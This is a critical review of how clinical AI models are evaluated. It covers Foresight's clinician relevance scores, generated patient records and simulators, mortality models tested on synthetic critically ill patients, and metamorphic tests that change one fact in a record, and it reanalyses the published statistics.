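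Two consultants and three registrars (doctors in specialist training) wrote the 34 timelines, each describing a simulated case much like a teaching vignette. For each timeline, the model returned five candidate disorders, and the clinicians scored each one for relevance. Kraljevic and colleagues chose relevance over accuracy because the clinicians often disagreed about which candidate was most correct.

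The judges were probably coauthors, since in the preprint Kraljevic and colleagues credit the "clinical validation" to six of the paper's authors. They don't mention mixing in forecasts from any other source, so the clinicians presumably knew that every candidate came from the model.

The published counts are cumulative. Clinicians judged 33 of 34 top forecasts relevant, then 65 of 68 for the top two, 92 of 102 for the top three, 121 of 136 for the top four and 150 of 170 for the top five. Subtracting each count from the next gives 33, 32, 27, 29 and 29 relevant forecasts out of 34 at ranks one to five. The fifth forecast was therefore judged relevant 85% of the time, almost as often as the first, which suggests that the standard for relevance was not very demanding.

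Kraljevic and colleagues report 86% agreement among the clinicians, which is evidently the average agreement between pairs. All five clinicians agreed on 121 of the 170 forecasts, four agreed on 26, and three on 23. In a four-to-one vote, six of the ten possible pairs agree, and in a three-to-two vote, four do. Averaging over all forecasts gives 86%.

Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because the clinicians called nearly everything relevant. If the published counts follow the majority view, about 84% of the individual votes were for "relevant". Two clinicians voting at random at that rate would agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

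κ = (0.858 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.47

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most conventions call 0.47 moderate.

### How the 97% relates to the 93% and to real patients

King's College London's own announcement, *Researchers investigate ability of their new AI tool to predict medical events* (2024), gives 93% for the clinicians' test. This figure is based on a different set of forecasts, drawn from all five candidates per timeline rather than just the top one, but limited to the 121 on which the clinicians were unanimous. They judged 113 of these relevant. The announcement does state this condition, but a reader could easily take "agreed on the forecasted medical event" to mean that the clinicians had made the same forecast themselves, when they had actually agreed on whether the model's forecast was relevant.

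Leaving out the disputed forecasts raises the score. Among those 49, the paper counts 35 as relevant, or 71%. With all 170 included, the result is 88%. (The three agreement groups add up to 148 relevant forecasts, two fewer than the overall count of 150, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

| Patients | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Top one | Clinicians consider it relevant | 97% |
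| Invented | Top five, unanimous votes only | Clinicians consider it relevant | 93% |
| Invented | Top five, all votes | Clinicians consider it relevant | 88% |
| Real, King's | Top ten | At least one appears within 30 days | 68% |
| Real, King's | Top one | It appears within 30 days | 30% |

The uncertainty around the 97% is also larger than the paper suggests. Kraljevic and colleagues give a 95% interval of 91% to 100%, which matches the textbook approximation p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). For 33 of 34, that formula actually gives 91.4% to 102.7%, and an upper limit above 100% is a sign that it doesn't suit such a small sample with so few failures. An exact interval avoids the problem. Its lower limit is the true rate p at which 33 or more successes in 34 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

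p³⁴ + 34 p³³ (1 − p) = 0.025

The solution is about 0.85, so the data are compatible with one in seven top forecasts being irrelevant. For 150 of 170 forecasts, Kraljevic and colleagues give an interval of 88% to 99%, which oddly puts the estimate of 88% at the very bottom. The textbook formula gives 83% to 93%, and even that is probably too narrow because the five forecasts for each patient are not independent.

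The main published measure for real patients is precision@10 for new disorders, which was 0.68 at King's, 0.76 at the mental health trust and 0.88 in MIMIC-III. Precision@10 normally means the share of ten predictions that are correct, but here Foresight lists ten disorders and the list counts as correct if at least one appears in the patient's record within 30 days. UKAuthority's *NHS team develops AI tool for health predictions* reported that Foresight correctly identified "the next 10 possible disorders" 68% of the time, which sounds as if all ten were correct.

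The scoring also helps the model somewhat, because it discards forecasts that differ from the next real event in whether they are disorders or whether they are new to the patient. The higher figures for the other two datasets may partly reflect denser records, since one of ten guesses is more likely to match when staff record more disorders in a month. The average timeline had 75 concepts over 3.3 years at King's, 387 over 6.9 years at the mental health trust, and 123 over half a year in MIMIC-III.

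The clinicians' 97% is best compared with the 30% in the last row of the table, which is for the same model version and rank. The 30% somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because a doctor may record a correctly forecast disease months late, and the extraction program misses about a fifth of the concepts in the notes. Still, when Kraljevic and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the disorder appeared at any later point in the record, the figure rose only to 38%.

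### Would a list of common disorders have scored nearly as well?

A diagnosis can be relevant without being correct. A doctor who sees a confused patient with an unsteady walk might reasonably consider five relevant diagnoses, only one of which is true. The clinicians' test therefore measures whether Foresight produces a sensible list of possibilities, which is useful to know, but it does not measure forecasting accuracy.

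A high score is also easier to reach when the model forecasts closely related concepts. In the one timeline that the article prints in full, a patient has a lumbar puncture after a series of symptoms. The model forecast normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), hydrocephalus, dementia, Alzheimer's disease and high blood pressure, and the clinicians accepted the first four. Normal pressure hydrocephalus is a kind of hydrocephalus, and Alzheimer's disease is a kind of dementia, so those four forecasts cover only two groups of conditions.

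The fifth forecast indirectly supports the model. The clinicians rejected high blood pressure as irrelevant to the case, even though it is very common at that patient's age. They would presumably have rejected a fixed list of the most frequent disorders in many of the other timelines too, so such a list would probably have scored well below 88%. Kraljevic and colleagues describe this type of error as typical of the model. In their example, an older patient's record ends in crushing chest pain and the model forecasts cataracts.

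A better baseline would be a list of the disorders that most often follow the last concept or two in the timeline. After a lumbar puncture in an older patient with memory problems, this list might well include dementia and hydrocephalus. It would need no neural network and might have come close to Foresight's score. The article reports no such baseline for the invented patients or, in its main results, for the real ones, though it mentions that an older type of recurrent network did 40% worse on real records. With 34 timelines, the baseline would have to do quite badly for the difference to be statistically significant. If its top choice had been relevant in 28 cases and the model's in 33, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

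Kraljevic and colleagues describe the model on their demonstration website as "geared towards common high-level SNOMED-CT concepts". They add that it works better with long timelines and can give strange forecasts for very short ones. Outsiders can't use the site to repeat the clinicians' test because it offers only the MIMIC-III version.

Neither version of the paper states how many of the 34 timelines, if any, concerned a rare disease. Many rare diseases could not have been tested anyway, because before training, Kraljevic and colleagues removed every concept that occurred fewer than 100 times in a dataset, partly to protect patients' privacy. The model could neither recognise such a disease in a timeline nor forecast it. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the frequency effects behind the Klinefelter's result.

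Some diseases that are rare in the general population did stay in the vocabulary, but their results are hard to trust. An appendix to the preprint lists the concepts with the highest precision on new events. For King's, the list includes transaldolase deficiency, an inherited disorder described in only a few dozen people worldwide, with 41 correct forecasts and no false ones. Either the extraction program was mislabeling some other phrase in the notes as this disorder, or the correct forecasts came repeatedly from the same handful of patients. Kraljevic and colleagues mark another entry on the list, an alcohol screening test, as an extraction error.

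### How far clinicians can serve as the standard

The same appendix lists the concepts with the lowest precision, and at King's these are mostly everyday problems such as sprains, chickenpox, acne and hand fractures. Of 1,381 forecasts of a sprained ligament, 145 were correct. Real patients get such things at unpredictable times, whatever else is in their records. The Foresight test lacked a control in which clinicians also scored the disorders that real patients went on to have. They would surely have called some of those disorders irrelevant, because a patient with suspected dementia can also sprain an ankle. A model's forecasts could therefore score higher on relevance than the disorders that actually occurred.

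Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, used real records as a control. Three clinicians scored 20 real records and 20 generated by a model called Coogee for realism on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which were which. The generated records were complete hospital histories, and judging those is a different task from judging predictions for an invented patient.

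Two of the clinicians read each record as a whole and asked whether the diagnoses, tests and treatments made sense together. On average, they scored the generated records 1.3 and 1.5 points below the real ones, differences that could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.09). Another clinician checked for specific violations, such as laboratory values that were implausible or didn't fit the diagnoses. This clinician scored the two groups 2.5 points apart and accepted all 20 real records but only eight of the generated ones. The Foresight clinicians scored forecasts for relevance, which is closer to reading a record as a whole, so they may have missed problems that a check for specific violations would have caught.

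The real records did not get full marks either, and one of the two story readers gave them an average of 6.3. Real records contain odd prescriptions, missing entries and coincidences, and a clinician who expects a coherent story will mark some of these down.

Zhou and colleagues then had a language model filter out generated records that seemed inconsistent, and repeated the review. The gap between the rule-checker's average scores for real and generated records shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1, which they take as evidence that the filter works. But the gap shrank mostly because the average for real records fell by 1.2 points, while the average for generated records rose by only 0.2. Both story readers gave the filtered records lower average scores than the unfiltered ones. The best human evidence for the filter is that the rule-checker accepted 65% of generated records, up from 40%, a difference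 of five records out of 20. Three other language models also served as judges, and all of them scored the filtered records higher than the unfiltered ones. The largest increase came from a model in the same family as the filter.

### Comparing generated futures with real ones

Foresight can also continue a timeline for as long as a user likes. Kraljevic and colleagues show examples that start from only a 43-year-old Black woman's age, sex and ethnicity, but the clinicians did not score these. They note that long simulations need considerably more testing. In a later paper, *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) write that Foresight generated a series of concepts over time that physicians found clinically relevant, but the physicians had judged only candidates for the next disorder.

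Developers of newer models have mostly started from real patients and compared the model's output with what happened next. Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it, and sampled possible futures of up to 20 years. Comet's simulated years were also compared with real ones. In *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on histories written out as text. They measured its forecast error on patients in intensive care and patients with lung cancer or Alzheimer's disease, according to the trade article *LLM powered digital twin model improves clinical forecasting*. None of these tests used histories invented by clinicians.

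Akagi and colleagues ran one of the most thorough comparisons. They trained a simulator on records from the University of Tokyo Hospital up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 7,907 patients admitted in 2023. At noon on each day of a hospital stay, up to day 30, they gave the model the patient's history so far and had it simulate the next seven days 256 times. This produced 26.5 million simulated futures for 103,579 real ones. (With about 13 starting points per patient, often a day apart, the real futures overlap heavily and are worth far fewer independent cases.)

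They also included a kind of baseline that the Foresight study lacked, one that ignores the patient's history and reproduces the overall distribution of events in the 2022 records. The simulator matched the real frequencies of diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory tests better than this baseline, with correlations above 0.98. Akagi and colleagues compared laboratory test values using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. The median was 0.018 for the simulator and 0.040 for the baseline.

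The baseline's score is low too, although it uses no information about the individual patient. Aggregate fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a model makes good use of a particular patient's history. These comparisons also covered only the most frequent codes, which together make up 90% of events, so they provide no evidence about rare diseases.

Predictions for individual patients are a harder test. Akagi and colleagues estimated risks by repeated simulation, as the Comet team did, for eight outcomes including death in hospital and need for a blood transfusion. For each outcome, the predicted number of events was close to the real number. A model that gave every patient the base rate would achieve this too, so how well the simulator ranks patients by risk matters more. It ranked them better than chance, often by a wide margin, but Akagi and colleagues did not compare it with models built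 for each outcome.

They suggest that researchers could edit a patient's attributes or treatments and simulate what would follow. Their evaluation doesn't show whether those simulations would be plausible, so someone would have to judge them too.

A generated future can also have the right frequencies but the wrong relationships between a patient's measurements. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, tested this with two small models, a recurrent network and a two-layer transformer. One dataset followed 8,916 HIV patients monthly for five years, and the other followed 3,910 patients with dangerously low blood pressure hourly for two days. The models learned from the first two-thirds of each history and then generated the rest. To imitate irregular visits, Kuo and colleagues randomly deleted records from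 the training histories, leaving gaps of up to 35 months or 28 hours.

Even with the longest gaps, both models reproduced the distribution of each variable, but they did not reliably reproduce the correlations between variables. In HIV, for instance, the amount of virus in the blood and the number of immune cells normally move in opposite directions under treatment. A model can get the range of both right and still generate patients in whom the two are unrelated.

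Kuo and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their general conclusion that this kind of training does not transfer cleanly from language to medical records. They trained each model for only ten passes through a few thousand histories, and the recurrent network had just 64 hidden units. The HIV dataset also appears to be synthetic, since the paper they cite for it is about generating such data with a neural network. Akagi and colleagues, who had hundreds of millions of records, found that correlations between laboratory values in their simulations closely matched the real ones (r above 0.98). Small models and sparse data may therefore explain the failure. Coogee's results suggest that larger models have a subtler version of the problem. The frequencies of its codes matched the real ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and pairs of diagnoses occurred together about as often as they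 should (r = 0.93), yet the clinicians found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of the generated records they read.

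## Synthetic patients who are critically ill or getting worse

The right answer seems clearer for critically ill synthetic patients than for Foresight's invented timelines. Clinicians may disagree about which diagnosis an invented patient should get next, but all would agree that a patient with an oxygen saturation of 34% is in danger. Pias and colleagues constructed 177,507 critically ill synthetic patients to test models that predict death in hospital, and most of the models often failed to raise an alert.

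The best-known result, reported in the abstract, is that the models missed 66% of the injuries in the synthesized cases. The main text doesn't show how Pias and colleagues calculated this figure. They use "injury" mainly for cases defined by a coma score, and in his dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), Pias refers to 66% of the test cases "involving injuries". The figure therefore probably covers only the 970 coma-score cases.

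The test cases were altered records of patients who had survived, but news reports made the finding sound broader. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that some models didn't recognise about 66% of injuries that could lead to death in hospital, and TechTarget ran the headline *Study: ML mortality prediction misses 66% of severe injuries*.

### The models and their alert thresholds

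The hospital models receive 17 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and coma scores, recorded over 48 hours in intensive care. Pias and colleagues trained them separately on MIMIC-III (21,139 samples, 13.2% of them deaths) and on eICU, a dataset from several hospitals (30,681 samples, 11.5% of them deaths).

The most detailed results are for three models trained on MIMIC-III. The first is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network related to Doctor AI's, with 7,569 parameters. The second is a channel-wise LSTM with about 153,000 parameters, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. The third is logistic regression, which can't take a time series as input, so it uses 714 summary statistics, such as the mean and minimum of each measurement over parts of the 48 hours. The tests also included a transformer and three methods that combine decision trees (random forest,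 XGBoost and AdaBoost).

To predict five-year cancer survival, Pias and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network and the same tree methods on 248,751 breast cancer and 205,555 lung cancer cases from a US registry. These models take a single record per patient, so they aren't sequence models, but the tests work the same way.

After training, Pias and colleagues calibrated the models with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the death rate among validation patients who had similar scores and never reverses the order of two scores. They then tried every alert threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. From the three thresholds with the best F1 for the rarer outcome, they chose the one with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths flagged and the share of survivors not flagged. The threshold for the MIMIC-III LSTM was 0.22, averaged over three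 training runs. The cancer models predict survival, so they raise an alert when a prediction is below the threshold, which was 0.71 for breast cancer and 0.34 for lung cancer.

### How the test cases were made

Every hospital case started from a real patient, called a seed, who had survived and whose measurements were in healthy ranges. All but 12 of the 177,507 cases were variations on five seeds.

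In the simplest test, Pias and colleagues varied one vital sign across its observed range and left everything else unchanged. For each value in the range, they drew 48 random numbers around it, one per hour, using the variance of that vital sign in the whole dataset. They write that their method keeps the time series continuous, but the algorithm in Pias's dissertation draws each hour independently, which would make a patient's breathing rate vary as much from one hour to the next as it does across all patients. Other test cases changed two vital signs at once, or six: both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature.

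The coma-score cases use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. A total of 8 or less means severe injury and 9 to 12 means moderate injury. Pias and colleagues tested all 120 combinations of the three scores, plus cases in which they varied two scores and held the third at a healthy value.

The remaining 12 cases show patients who get worse over the 48 hours. To make them, Pias and colleagues used gradient ascent on the trained LSTM. If y is the predicted risk of death and xᵢ is one of the inputs, each step computes

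xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + α ∂y/∂xᵢ

where α sets the size of the step. Nine cases have one deteriorating vital sign each (falling systolic blood pressure, rising breathing rate or falling temperature), and the other three have falling oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic blood pressure together. For the single-sign cases, the search took between 27 and 218 steps.

Two doctors reviewed 18 of the test cases, including all 12 deteriorating ones, and gave each a risk of death between 0 and 1. Pias and colleagues labelled the other 177,489 according to published ranges for vital signs. A patient whose values stay in a critical range counts as a death, and the model is correct if its predicted risk for that patient exceeds the alert threshold.

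### What the models missed

The models performed very differently depending on the type of case. The table gives the share of cases for which each model raised an alert.

| Synthetic patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in critical ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign deteriorating (9 cases) | 22% | 56% | 44% |
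| Three vital signs deteriorating (3 cases) | 67% | 100% | 0% |

None of these three models raised an alert for an abnormally low breathing rate or low blood glucose. The LSTM's prediction hardly changed with glucose, while logistic regression responded to high glucose but not to low glucose. Both LSTMs also missed high body temperature. For severe hypothermia, the channel-wise LSTM raised its risk estimate only to between 0.01 and 0.08. Low oxygen saturation had little effect on either LSTM and a much larger effect on logistic regression.

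The LSTM and the transformer both correctly gave a higher risk for low and high systolic blood pressure. The transformer responded more strongly than the LSTM to fast breathing and low temperature, but it also missed slow breathing and high temperature. Logistic regression can't learn such a U-shaped relationship because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had negative coefficients in the logistic regression model, which helps explain its 6.2%. When six vital signs were critically high at once, its predicted risk fell below the seed's in every case.

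In the coma-score tests, the neural networks sometimes assigned higher risk to moderate injuries than to severe ones. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with full marks for eyes and speech but the lowest score for movement. When the movement score rose from 1 to 3, which is an improvement, the risk went up to 0.58. The ordinary LSTM gave a patient with a total of 7 a much higher chance of survival than one with a total of 9.

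Several of these patients could hardly exist. The one with a total of 7 has the lowest scores for eyes and movement and the highest for speech, so this person would converse normally but not open their eyes or move, even in response to pain. Testing all 120 combinations guarantees many such cases. Still, the reversals show that the networks had not learned a consistent relationship between the scores and the risk. Logistic regression did learn one, giving every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3 and mild injuries a consistently low risk.

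Pias reports that a model trained on the MIMIC-III benchmark identified 88.7% of real patients who survived but only 57% of those who died. Missing 43% of real deaths is already a serious weakness. The LSTM missed a larger share of synthetic patients (62% of those with one abnormal sign and 54% of those with several), but the difference is smaller than the headline suggests.

The probes also revealed a difference between two models that did not show up in held-out tests. On validation patients, the LSTM and the channel-wise LSTM had almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, about 0.57 and 0.56. On synthetic patients, the channel-wise LSTM was clearly worse than the LSTM with one abnormal sign and clearly better with several.

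### What the gradients and neurons show

Gradient ascent follows the LSTM's sensitivities, so it mostly finds patients to whom the LSTM already responds. It raised the breathing rate and lowered the temperature and systolic blood pressure, all changes that also increased the LSTM's predicted risk in the single-sign tests. Slow breathing was one of the LSTM's worst failures, but gradient ascent never produced a patient with slow breathing, so a tester who relied on this method alone would probably have missed the failure.

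The search can also produce values that no living patient could have. An appendix to Pias's dissertation lists single-sign searches beyond the 12 cases. In one, diastolic blood pressure ended at about 1 mmHg. In all three searches on oxygen saturation, it fell to 0% from between 69% and 81%, which was already far too low for a healthy seed. The LSTM's highest risk estimate at 0% was 0.15, so it rated these patients as likely to survive and had not learned that extremely low oxygen saturation is deadly.

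Pias and colleagues nevertheless conclude that oxygen saturation is one of the LSTM's top features, because it fell in all three cases with several deteriorating signs. Elsewhere in the paper, they rank it 15th by importance and use that ranking to explain why the LSTM responds weakly to it. A gradient measured near one healthy patient may not match a feature's importance across all patients, so the three cases are weak evidence that oxygen saturation is a top feature.

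To see where the signal gets lost inside the network, Pias and colleagues recorded the outputs of the 16 neurons in one of the LSTM's layers. For each neuron i, they averaged the activation a over a range of values of a vital sign, such as the normal or the critically low range:

NZAᵢ(n₁, n₂) = (1 / |n₁ − n₂|) Σₖ aᵢ(k), for k from n₁ to n₂

They then took the average absolute difference between two ranges over all b = 16 neurons:

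ΔNZA = (1/b) Σᵢ |NZAᵢ(range 1) − NZAᵢ(range 2)|

Most differences were between 0.01 and 0.04. The differences between low and normal temperature and between high and normal breathing rate were larger, at 0.14–0.16, which is consistent with the LSTM's predictions. These results suggest that the signal for glucose and diastolic blood pressure is lost before it reaches the output.

There is no standard for what counts as a low ΔNZA, and its possible range is narrow. The output of a standard LSTM neuron lies between −1 and 1, and Pias and colleagues passed it through a sigmoid function, which compresses that range to 0.27–0.73. The largest possible difference for one neuron is therefore about 0.46. If one of the 16 neurons changed by that much and the others did not change, ΔNZA would be 0.46 / 16, or about 0.03. This would count as a low response, even though one neuron could be enough to change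 the prediction. ΔNZA also does not account for how much weight the output layer gives to each neuron, so the predictions are better evidence.

### Whether the labels are right

All the critical-range cases have the same label, so the accuracy figures are the share of cases that triggered an alert. A model that raised an alert for every patient would score 100%. The usefulness of these figures therefore depends heavily on whether an alert is the right response.

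The two doctors' estimates support this for the most extreme cases. One patient had a heart rate of 21, a glucose level of 22 mg/dL and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 0.75 and 0.95, while the LSTM predicted 0.084. The LSTM's predicted risk exceeded its threshold in three of the six cases with steady abnormal values.

The doctors were less sure about milder cases. Both gave a risk of 0.50 to a patient with very high blood pressure and an oxygen saturation of 68%. Their estimates were 0.90 and 0.40 for one patient with a falling temperature, and 0.40 and 0.30 for another. All of these are above the alert threshold of 0.22, so an alert would be reasonable, but "death" is a poor label for the last patient, whom both doctors thought more likely to survive than die. The doctors didn't see 177,489 of the cases, so those labels can't be checked against their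 estimates. In a dataset where 87% of patients survive, one mildly abnormal vital sign often won't justify an alert.

The breast cancer labels are clearly wrong in many cases. Pias and colleagues labelled a case as a death within five years if it showed a "strong presence of cancer", which they defined to include tumours under 20 mm and grade 2 cancers. They changed the grade in survivors' records to 4, the highest, and criticised the network for flagging only 6.7% of them. But by their own count, 2,362 of the registry's 3,002 patients with grade 4 cancer (79%) survived for five years, as did 81% of those with grade 3. A network that predicted these survival rates exactly would stay above the alert threshold of 0.71 and fail the test for almost every patient.

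Another problem with the tumour-size test is the range of sizes. Pias and colleagues varied the size from 0 to 986 mm because that was the range in the registry. With sizes spread about evenly over that range, roughly four-fifths of the test cases have a tumour more than 20 cm across, and the largest is nearly a metre.

Combining a very advanced tumour, ten or more positive lymph nodes and grade 4 led the network to raise an alert for 90% of records from survivors and 98.9% of records from patients who had died. The lung cancer network seemed more responsive even to single changes, raising alerts for 80.1% of cases when only tumour size changed and 92.9% when only lymph nodes changed. But 84% of the lung cancer patients in the registry died, so a network that mostly predicted the base rate would also have raised many alerts.

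Pias and colleagues contrast the breast cancer network's average of 48.9% on synthetic cases with a reported accuracy of 90% for real deaths. The labels account for part of this gap, and the 90% figure is doubtful. When they set the grade to 3 in the records of patients who had died, the network flagged only 65.8% of them. It would be odd for the network to flag 90% of such patients before that change.

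### How far the cases lie from real patients

Pias and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how unusual their test sets were. This is the average amount by which the values in one dataset would have to move for its distribution to match that of another. They computed it for each measurement and averaged the results. The distance from the MIMIC-III training data was 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. For breast cancer, it was 9.8 for the cases with three altered attributes and 2.1 for the ordinary test set.

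These numbers confirm that the synthetic patients are unlike the training patients, but they are otherwise hard to interpret. If the ordinary test set was a random sample of the same data, its distance should have been close to zero, not 12.4. The distance also depends on units, because moving glucose by 50 mg/dL adds far more to it than moving temperature by 3 °C. Pias and colleagues suggest that the breast cancer network did better partly because its test cases had shifted less (9.8 against 33.4). But the two datasets use unrelated units, and the breast cancer cases had shifted more relative to their ordinary test set.

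Averaging over separate measurements also doesn't address the main problem with the single-sign cases, the combination of values. A patient who takes five breaths a minute for two days would not normally keep a healthy oxygen saturation and heart rate. Hospital staff also would not leave that breathing rate, or a dangerously low glucose level, untreated for 48 hours. Treatment can make such patients' recorded outcomes better than their vital signs suggest. The training data may contain no patient like the one in the test.

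Pias and colleagues acknowledge that the shift makes poor performance "somewhat expected", but they consider it unacceptable because the cases could occur in real life. This is convincing for patients whose vital signs are all failing together. For an isolated abnormal sign, they would first have to compare the predicted risk with the death rate among held-out patients who had that sign. They note that individual measurements are distributed fairly similarly in patients who died and patients who survived. If most real patients with one abnormal sign survive, a low prediction could be well calibrated.

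### How much depends on the alert threshold

The seeds were exceptionally healthy for intensive-care patients, so the models gave them very low starting risks. To pass, a model must raise the risk from almost zero to more than 0.22 after a single change. The channel-wise LSTM's response to hypothermia reached 0.08 at most, which counts as a complete miss even though it could be a large relative increase.

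Pias and colleagues also ran a less demanding test, checking only whether the predicted risk increased compared with the seed (a simple metamorphic relation). With six vital signs critically high, the channel-wise LSTM's risk increased in over 90% of cases and the LSTM's in two-thirds. The two models raised alerts in only 69.3% and 45.7% of cases with several abnormal signs, respectively, so part of the failure is that the risk rose too little.

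The deteriorating cases depend even more on the threshold. Pias lists the risks that three training runs of the LSTM gave to the nine patients with one worsening sign, 27 values in total. For each patient, the highest of the three values is 0.22 or 0.23, presumably because the search stopped once it reached the threshold. Nine of the 27 values are at least 0.22. None would have triggered an alert with a threshold of 0.24, which the LSTM trained on eICU used, and 19 would have with a threshold of 0.15. The average over the three runs is below 0.22 for all nine patients, so even the reported five detections out of nine depend on how one combines the runs.

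### Whether patient data alone are "grossly insufficient"

Pias and colleagues conclude that models trained only on patient data are "grossly insufficient" and can't capture basic clinical knowledge, such as the high risk of death in patients with extremely low coma scores. But logistic regression, trained on the same patients as the two LSTMs, did learn this. The LSTM and the transformer learned that both high and low systolic blood pressure are dangerous. In their results, Pias and colleagues also describe the random forest as responding well to most vital signs in both hospital datasets, though in the discussion they list it among the methods with low responsiveness. The experiments show that these particular models have gaps, which differ from model to model, but not that patient data could never fill them.

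Attempts to improve the training data did not help much. SMOTE and AdaSyn, which create artificial examples of the rarer outcome by interpolating between real ones, did not fix most of the failures. AdaSyn improved the LSTM's response to high systolic blood pressure but did poorly in the other tests. Giving more weight to deaths during training improved the results for low systolic blood pressure in eICU but worsened them in MIMIC-III. Pias and colleagues infer that changing the training data is not a feasible solution.

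That goes further than the experiment supports. Interpolating between existing patients can't add values more extreme than theirs, so it doesn't test what would happen with more real patients in the critical ranges. The two methods also made the MIMIC-III model worse overall, reducing its area under the precision-recall curve on validation patients from 0.57 to just under 0.40. Reweighting counted each death about six times as heavily as each survivor, which mainly raises everyone's raw score. Calibration then brings the scores back down to the real death rates, so a small effect isn't surprising.

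Pias and colleagues recommend building in medical knowledge instead, for example with fixed rules that catch obviously ill patients before their records reach the model. Such rules would handle many single-sign cases, since a bedside monitor can already sound an alarm when a patient's breathing slows to five breaths a minute. The researchers caution that it is harder to write rules for changes over time.

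In his dissertation, Pias tried two ways of combining rules with training. The first penalizes the model during training when its predictions violate medical constraints, such as the expected rise in risk around a critical glucose level. This improved recall by 27% for critically high glucose and by 7% for the full glucose test set. The second combines XGBoost with a decision tree based on clinical rules. This improved the accuracy of early sepsis detection by 4%.

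The penalty is almost certain to improve results somewhat on synthetic patients, because it trains the model on much the same rules that determine their labels. Pias therefore also tested these models on real MIMIC-III patients, grouped by their vital signs. This comparison is more informative, because a rule that raises the predicted risk for every patient with high glucose is useful only if it helps the model identify more of the patients who die without flagging too many who recover.

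## Changing one fact in a patient record

Many of the doubts about Pias and colleagues' results concern their labels, because someone had to decide how high each synthetic patient's risk should be. A paired test requires less medical judgement. The tester scores a record, changes one fact, scores it again, and checks whether the prediction moved in the expected direction or stayed the same. The tester doesn't need to know the patient's true risk, but does need to be right about the expected direction. In a 2026 pilot study on heart disease, several of the reported failures may come from reversed labels in the data.

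### How a paired test works

Let f(x) be the predicted risk for a record x, and x′ the same record after the change. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, define three types of metamorphic relation. In an increasing relation, raising a value should not lower the risk:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

In a decreasing relation, raising a value should not increase the risk:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε

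In an invariance relation, the change should make almost no difference:

|f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

The tolerance ε keeps small changes in predicted risk from counting as failures. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.01 for the first two types and 0.05 for invariance. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.30, and the tester adds ten years to the patient's age. A new risk of 0.295 passes the increasing relation because the drop is within 0.01, while 0.28 violates it. The violation rate is the share of tested records that fail.

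A prediction that doesn't change satisfies all three formulas, so a model that gave every patient the same risk would pass every test. A tester could require a minimum rise instead, but would then have to decide how large the effect should be, which is the kind of judgement that paired tests are meant to avoid.

Changing only one fact can also make a record contradict itself. Wu and colleagues propose 12 relations for intensive care, which they have not yet tried on patients. One of them adds two points to the SOFA score, a summary of organ failure that hospitals calculate from measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine. If the tester raises only the score, it no longer matches the measurements, but if the tester changes the measurements too, the result no longer isolates one fact.

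*RetainVis* (2018) describes an early tool for editing patient histories. A user can add or remove a patient's codes, move visits to other dates, and see the recomputed risk of heart failure. In its worked example, a patient who went on to develop heart failure had a predicted risk of only 0.076. After an analyst deleted injuries and painkillers from the record and moved some visits closer together, the predicted risk rose to 0.600. But the analyst had also told the program to give more weight to hypertension and three other codes, which retrains part of the model. Here too, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the edited history.

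CheckList, a testing method by Ribeiro and colleagues, brought invariance and directional tests to language models from metamorphic testing in software engineering. Because these tests compare two predictions, they work on data without labels, such as the records of patients whose outcomes are unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to unlabelled tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial model failed in 34.6% of cases.

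### Age, gender and ethnicity in clinical notes

In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. They then compared a model's average prediction across the versions. For age, they tried every value from 18 to 89, plus the marker that the dataset uses for patients over 90. They did not define a passing score, because a recorded outcome is only one of those the patient might have had and may reflect biased care.

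The three models had the same architecture and were trained on the same clinical notes. They differed only in their pretraining text. The table shows each model's AUROC for death in hospital and its average predicted risk of death for each version of the notes.

| Model | AUROC | Female | Male | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.843 | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| CORe | 0.840 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.229 |
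| BioBERT | 0.826 | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.117 |

The three models rank patients about equally well. But for the same patients, one predicts an average risk of 33% and another predicts 12%, so at least two of the three must be badly calibrated.

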